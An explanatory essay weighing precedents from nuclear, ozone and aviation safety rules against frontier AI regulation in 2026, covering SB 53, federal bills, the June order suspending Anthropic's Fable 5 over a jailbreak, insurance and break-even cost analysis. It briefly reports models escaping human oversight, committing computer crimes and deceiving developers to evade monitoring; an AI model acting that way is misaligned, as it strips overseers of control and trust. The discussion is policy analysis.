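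The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were built under a reformed system, in which the NRC approved the design and issued a single licence before the main construction began. They still cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion, and came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. A rule on aircraft impacts had forced changes to the building around the reactor, but builders also started before engineers had finished the detailed design, suppliers delivered faulty modules and the main contractor went bankrupt. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the increase in costs in the 1970s and a much smaller part of the increase at Vogtle. The best-supported complaint about regulation is that requirements changed during construction, which does little to show how strict they should have been at the start.

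### The order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He accused the agency of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost, and of ignoring the harm that pollution from other energy sources can do. Huber had made much the same complaint about regulators in 1983.

The order required the Commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The Commission also had to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. It had to set a high threshold for demanding design changes after construction began, and to reconsider the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that every additional unit of radiation adds the same risk of cancer, however small the total dose. That model is the basis for requiring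 plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when those doses are below the legal limit.

Most of the changes were due in 2026, with proposed rules in February and final ones in November. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered his department, which can authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence, to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle from its own radiation rules.

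The evidence supports some of these changes better than others. Limiting design changes during construction addresses the best-documented way regulation raised costs, and it need not make the finished plant less safe. Deciding faster whether to keep an existing reactor open also fits the evidence from Japan and Germany. Deadlines for reviewing new designs are riskier, because reviewers may have less experience with such designs, and a flaw they miss could appear in every reactor built from the same design.

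The German study shows that replacing a reactor with coal kills people, which would be true whatever dose the law allowed at the reactor's fence, so it doesn't support weaker radiation limits. There is also some tension in using deaths from air pollution to argue against the linear model, since researchers usually estimate those deaths by assuming that even low levels of pollution do some harm. That assumption has more direct support for air pollution, because researchers have studied very large populations at everyday levels. The effect of very small doses of radiation, if there is one, is too slight for most studies to detect. Someone could therefore reasonably accept the assumption for pollution and doubt it for radiation, but would need to compare the evidence for each.

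The order also left the Atomic Energy Act unchanged. The Commission can decide that a requirement was never necessary for adequate protection, if the safety evidence supports that. But under the 1987 ruling it can't lower the level of adequate protection because the old level was expensive or because coal is more harmful. So when the Commission defines the minimum level of safety, it may have to leave out the strongest argument for relaxing the rules, that costly reactors lead to more deaths from other fuels.

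## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

Most of the rules that frontier developers face today require disclosure, and very few could make them halt their work. Disclosure costs a developer little, but a long halt could cost the developer and its customers a great deal. Anyone who cites the fuel tank or ozone rules as a precedent for AI therefore has to say whether they are supporting a disclosure rule or one that could halt work.

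### What governments require now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the bill set no standards for these plans, so a developer has to describe how it limits the danger but can choose how much to limit it. In July 2025 the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths and injuries to 50.

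An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. Legislators then weakened SB 53 with amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and gave lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

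New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

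The American fines are trivial for an AI developer like Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. At that rate of revenue, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion, and losing the European market would cost far more.

Congress had three major AI bills before it in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe large differences:

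- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026).
- The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

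Even audits have met resistance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a federal draft from June. But the power to halt a model could impose a much heavier cost, and the government has already used that power once.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its most powerful model for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed an export licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company switched both models off for everyone.

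Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique in question had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments". David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, blamed Anthropic and accused it of refusing to fix the problem.

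The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also agreed to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

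This is the clearest case so far of a government imposing a concentrated loss on a frontier developer, but the loss was probably small. Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic took in about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. Losing all its sales for 19 days would have cost $2.4 billion, and the actual loss was presumably smaller because the order didn't affect the company's other models. Customers also lost little, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*, because the models had been out for only three days and most businesses hadn't yet built anything on them. Withdrawing a model after businesses have built on it could do them much more harm.

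FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to isolate the order's effect on the company. The forecast for Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 stayed at about $93 billion a year. But the chance that it would go public before 21 May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 percent, and a pessimistic estimate of its later market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. More than half of that damage disappeared once the government lifted the order. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

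The Anthropic export controls order is a poor precedent for weighing costs against risks, because people outside the government can't tell whether officials weighed them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the text. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. The order does show that a government can act against a large company before a disaster, at least when the action can be reversed quickly.

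### AI beside the earlier cases

The table compares frontier AI with the earlier cases on the features that did most to justify those rules or undermine them.

| | Ozone, 1987 | Fuel tanks, 2008 | Train control, 2008 | Nuclear power after 2011 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident record | No confirmed harm to people | Three explosions | About 10 deaths a year | Two very large releases | Security incidents, no mass deaths |
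| Failure rate | Forecast from tested chemistry | Known roughly | Known fairly well | Known very roughly | Unknown |
| Substitute or remedy | Substitutes within about five years | Inerting | System still in development | Coal and gas, which also kill | Older models, but no general remedy |
| Who had to act | Five American producers | Airlines and aircraft makers | 37 railroads | Reactor owners | A handful of developers |
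| Foreign rivals | Bound by treaty | Older European jets not covered | None that mattered | None that mattered | Outside American law |
| Benefit given up | Small | Almost none | Almost none | Large where reactors closed | Small for disclosure, perhaps huge for a delay |
| First failure survivable | Yes, but damage lasts decades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, but perhaps not always |

AI now has an accident record of a sort. In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders in a letter that models had escaped human oversight and committed computer crimes (ARI, 2026). The groups concluded that the most advanced systems clearly pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model, but they don't show how often a loss of control would lead to a catastrophe.

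The absence of a catastrophe is even less informative. Even if the yearly chance of an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19 were 50 percent, there would be a 6 percent chance of four years passing without one. Four years without a disaster therefore rule out hardly any of the estimates people hold. AI models also change so quickly that a good record with this year's models may not apply to next year's.

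Reports of near misses could fill some of the gap, as they could have in the airspace over Washington. But SB 53's amendments narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out cases, covered by the state laws, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A law that required reports of both kinds of incident would be more useful than either version.

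When Anthropic brought Fable back, it added a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. The filter resembles the early work on aircraft wiring, which dealt only with known sources of sparks. Frontier developers have no equivalent of inerting, which works whatever causes the spark. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find jailbreaks that defeat all of a model's safeguards.

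### A failure limit borrowed from aviation

Aviation regulators allow about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want governments to set a similar limit for AI. They point out that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American framework gives a number for acceptable risk. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A regulator sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies.
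2. Testers take an input, such as an image from a car's camera, make many small random changes to it and record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer each time.
3. If those scores follow a bell curve, or a standard transformation makes them do so, the testers calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set level of confidence.
4. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results and calculate how far the average could be from the truth.

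The method doesn't require testers to see inside the system, which suits companies that keep their models secret. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its results were within 1 percent of exact calculations, and it took under 16 minutes where the exact calculations took hours.

However, a margin of error of one percentage point is far too large for a limit of one in a billion. The procedure calculates its margin of error with *Hoeffding's inequality*, under which the average of *n* scores between 0 and 1 is off by *t* or more with probability at most *2e^(−2nt²)*. For 95 percent confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 18,000 inputs, and a margin of one in a billion requires about two billion billion. Testers can estimate very small probabilities for a single input only by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, and if the true distribution has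 a fat tail, their estimate will be much too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve.

The method also covers only random errors. An attacker searches for the variation that works instead of typing random ones, so Levy and Perl exclude malicious use. Their certificate would not have covered the jailbreak that led to the June order. The aviation standard therefore carries over fairly well to an AI system with a narrow job, such as automatic braking, but it is little help in judging whether a general model might assist a terrorist or escape its developer's control.

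### Few firms, and rivals abroad

Congress would regulate only a few AI companies. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act covers developers that spend heavily on AI research, so that smaller firms escape the burden. Having few companies to regulate makes enforcement easier, as it did with the five American producers of CFCs.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. DuPont similarly wanted an international limit on CFCs after the American ban on CFCs in spray cans had cost it sales to Europeans. AI companies that agree with competitors to delay or limit the release of high-risk models might now be breaking competition law. A bill announced in July by Sen. Schiff's office (2026) would let them make such agreements if they gave written notice.

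American law cannot bind a developer in China. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about this problem. Critics object to the comparison because AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect and depends much more on private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can still be useful as a source of concepts and of warnings from failed plans, and as a way to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

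That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't make nuclear policy a precedent for AI. The most useful lessons in Hatz's review are warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the studies, the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might well see a treaty freezing AI at its present level the same way. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

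Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched, and a delay that binds only American companies might produce such a race. The EPA found that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone, but acting alone on AI could increase the danger.

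### Insurance for a danger with no record

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests leaving some of the judgment to insurers. If the law made developers insure against losses too large for them to pay, insurers could inspect their work, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates *moral hazard*, where people take less care because someone else will pay. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's supervision reduces risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

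Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. He proposes a narrow mandate requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders. No developer could satisfy the mandate with an insurer that it owned alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

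An AI catastrophe could cost more than any one insurer or AI company can pay. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its own filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover one. The company's $131 billion in hand would cover less than 1 percent of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

A premium would at least give the public a probability that an insurer had staked money on. If an insurer charged $50 million a year for $10 billion of cover and expected to break even, it would be estimating the annual chance of a full claim at 1 in 200. But an insurer that pays at most $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $20 billion or $16 trillion. Insurance could therefore help much more with disasters near the threshold in SB 53 than with those that worry people most.

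### A cheap rule and a year's delay

Break-even analysis can show how much the choice between disclosure and delay matters. If ten developers each spent $50 million a year on testing, outside audits and incident reports, the annual total would be $500 million. This figure is a guess, but even one ten times higher would not change the results much.

The cost of a delay is much harder to estimate. Suppose the government bans the release of more capable models for one year, while people keep using the existing ones. Suppose also that new models would add $150 billion to the yearly output of the United States in the first year, $300 billion in the second and so on, levelling off in the tenth year at $1.5 trillion, or 5 percent of a $30 trillion economy. A one-year delay would make output $150 billion lower in each of those ten years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the total loss is worth $1.28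 trillion today.

The table shows how much each rule would need to reduce the probability of a catastrophe, for three sizes of catastrophe. The smallest does $1 billion of damage, the threshold in SB 53. The middle one costs as much as Covid-19. The largest kills five in nine Americans, the fraction that follows from Shulman and Thornley's definition, and costs about $1,830 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million.

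| Rule and cost | $1 billion | $16 trillion | $1,830 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting, $500 million a year | 50 points each year | 0.003 points each year | 0.00003 points each year |
| One-year delay, slow gains from AI, $0.26 trillion | Impossible | 1.6 points | 0.014 points |
| One-year delay, main case, $1.28 trillion | Impossible | 8 points | 0.07 points |
| One-year delay, fast gains from AI, $5.1 trillion | Impossible | 32 points | 0.28 points |

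(The slow and fast cases assume yearly steps of $30 billion and $600 billion.)

The cheap rule is easy to justify if AI could cause a disaster as costly as Covid-19. If the yearly chance of one were 1 in 1,000, the rule would have to prevent only one in 32 to be worth its cost. But it can't prevent any if nobody acts on the reports. Someone who believes that AI can cause only billion-dollar accidents could reasonably think even this rule a waste, because it would have to prevent one every two years.

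A year's delay makes sense only if the catastrophe might be enormous. In the main case, the delay has to cut the total risk of the largest catastrophe by at least 0.07 percentage points. If that risk is 10 percent, Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from AI, removing a hundredth of it would be more than enough. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the delay has to remove 70 percent of it, which is very hard to believe. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, even removing all of it would not be enough.

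If half the danger comes from developers whom the rule doesn't reach, the delay has to remove twice as large a share of the danger from those it does reach. If the delay lets less careful rivals take the lead, it may increase the risk, in which case it wouldn't be justified even if it cost nothing. An analyst might also reject the $1,830 trillion estimate of the loss, since Americans could never pay that much to avoid anything. Capping the loss at a tenth of that raises the required cut in risk to 0.7 points.

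The main case also leaves out lives that AI might save. If better models would eventually prevent 100,000 American deaths a year through new medicines, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 100,000 more deaths. Those lives would be worth $1 trillion in total, which would raise the required cut to about 0.12 points. The deaths would be as hard to trace as those that followed Germany's reactor closures.

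The loss could be severe for the companies even if the country could afford it. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, or about $42 billion a year if spread over ten years. At its third-quarter pace and an operating margin of 11 percent, the company makes an operating profit of about $7 billion a year. It could keep running its existing models on the leased computers, but if it had leased them expecting rapid growth, a year without new models might turn that profit into a large loss.

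### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates more formally how much growth people should give up to avoid extinction. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* that everyone dies. Society should stop using AI when a year of life becomes worth *g/δ* times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today, and this number rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

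Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, so the ratio of growth to risk, *g/δ*, is 10. If people value each doubling of their consumption equally, they should use AI for 40 years. They would be about 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction over that time would be one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, *g/δ* is only 5, and they should never start.

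People who agree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth it would bring can still reach very different answers about how much risk to accept. Much depends on how much people would enjoy being many times richer, which economists have never been able to observe. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

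His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), considers spending money to make AI safer instead of stopping it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of them. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones concludes that in most scenarios the country should spend at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

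One percent of a $30 trillion economy is $300 billion a year, or 600 times the cost of the cheap rule. His result depends on whether the money would make AI any safer. Airlines could buy inerting systems, but much of the spending on AI safety would have to go to research that may fail. That is a reason to increase the spending in stages and check what it achieves.

### What each view concludes, and what would change it

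Supporters of precaution can easily defend a rule that requires the country to give up almost nothing. Nobody has reliable probabilities and the worst outcome is terrible, so the case for such a rule comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, the principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The case for delaying AI meets them much less clearly, because people may care a great deal about the benefits AI could bring. Someone who follows maximin strictly would still impose a delay, but only if they were sure that it made the worst outcome less bad. If the delay let a careless rival take the lead, it would be unclear whether maximin supported it.

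Defenders of cost-benefit analysis would also accept the cheap rule, unless they thought a very large AI disaster was almost impossible. They would disagree about a delay, depending on how large they thought the risk was and how much a year could reduce it. They would probably prefer a power to stop a model that fails a test over a ban on all new models, because it costs much less and targets a known danger.

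Sceptics would count the medicines and other benefits that a delay postpones, and doubt that officials know how to use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Casper and colleagues, would still accept incident reports. Sceptics can fairly complain that the June order took away a widely used product on evidence the public never saw. But the order led to a better filter within three weeks, so a short halt with a specific aim can be useful.

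Much of this disagreement is about facts that people could find out:

- Complete reports of near misses would show whether control over AI is getting better or worse. If there were 20 serious escapes this year and the number doubled annually, there would be 80 in two years. If it halved, there would be five.
- Economic statistics will show whether better models add closer to $30 billion or $600 billion a year to output.
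- Regulators could record what researchers found during any halt, and how far foreign developers caught up in the meantime.
- Tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive would show how often inspectors miss a dangerous one.

Evidence that inspectors can recognise deceptive models would strengthen the case for testing each model before release and weaken the case for a general delay. Evidence that they can't would do the reverse, because they couldn't safely approve any model. None of this evidence could show whether the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, although a decision about a long delay may depend on which is right.
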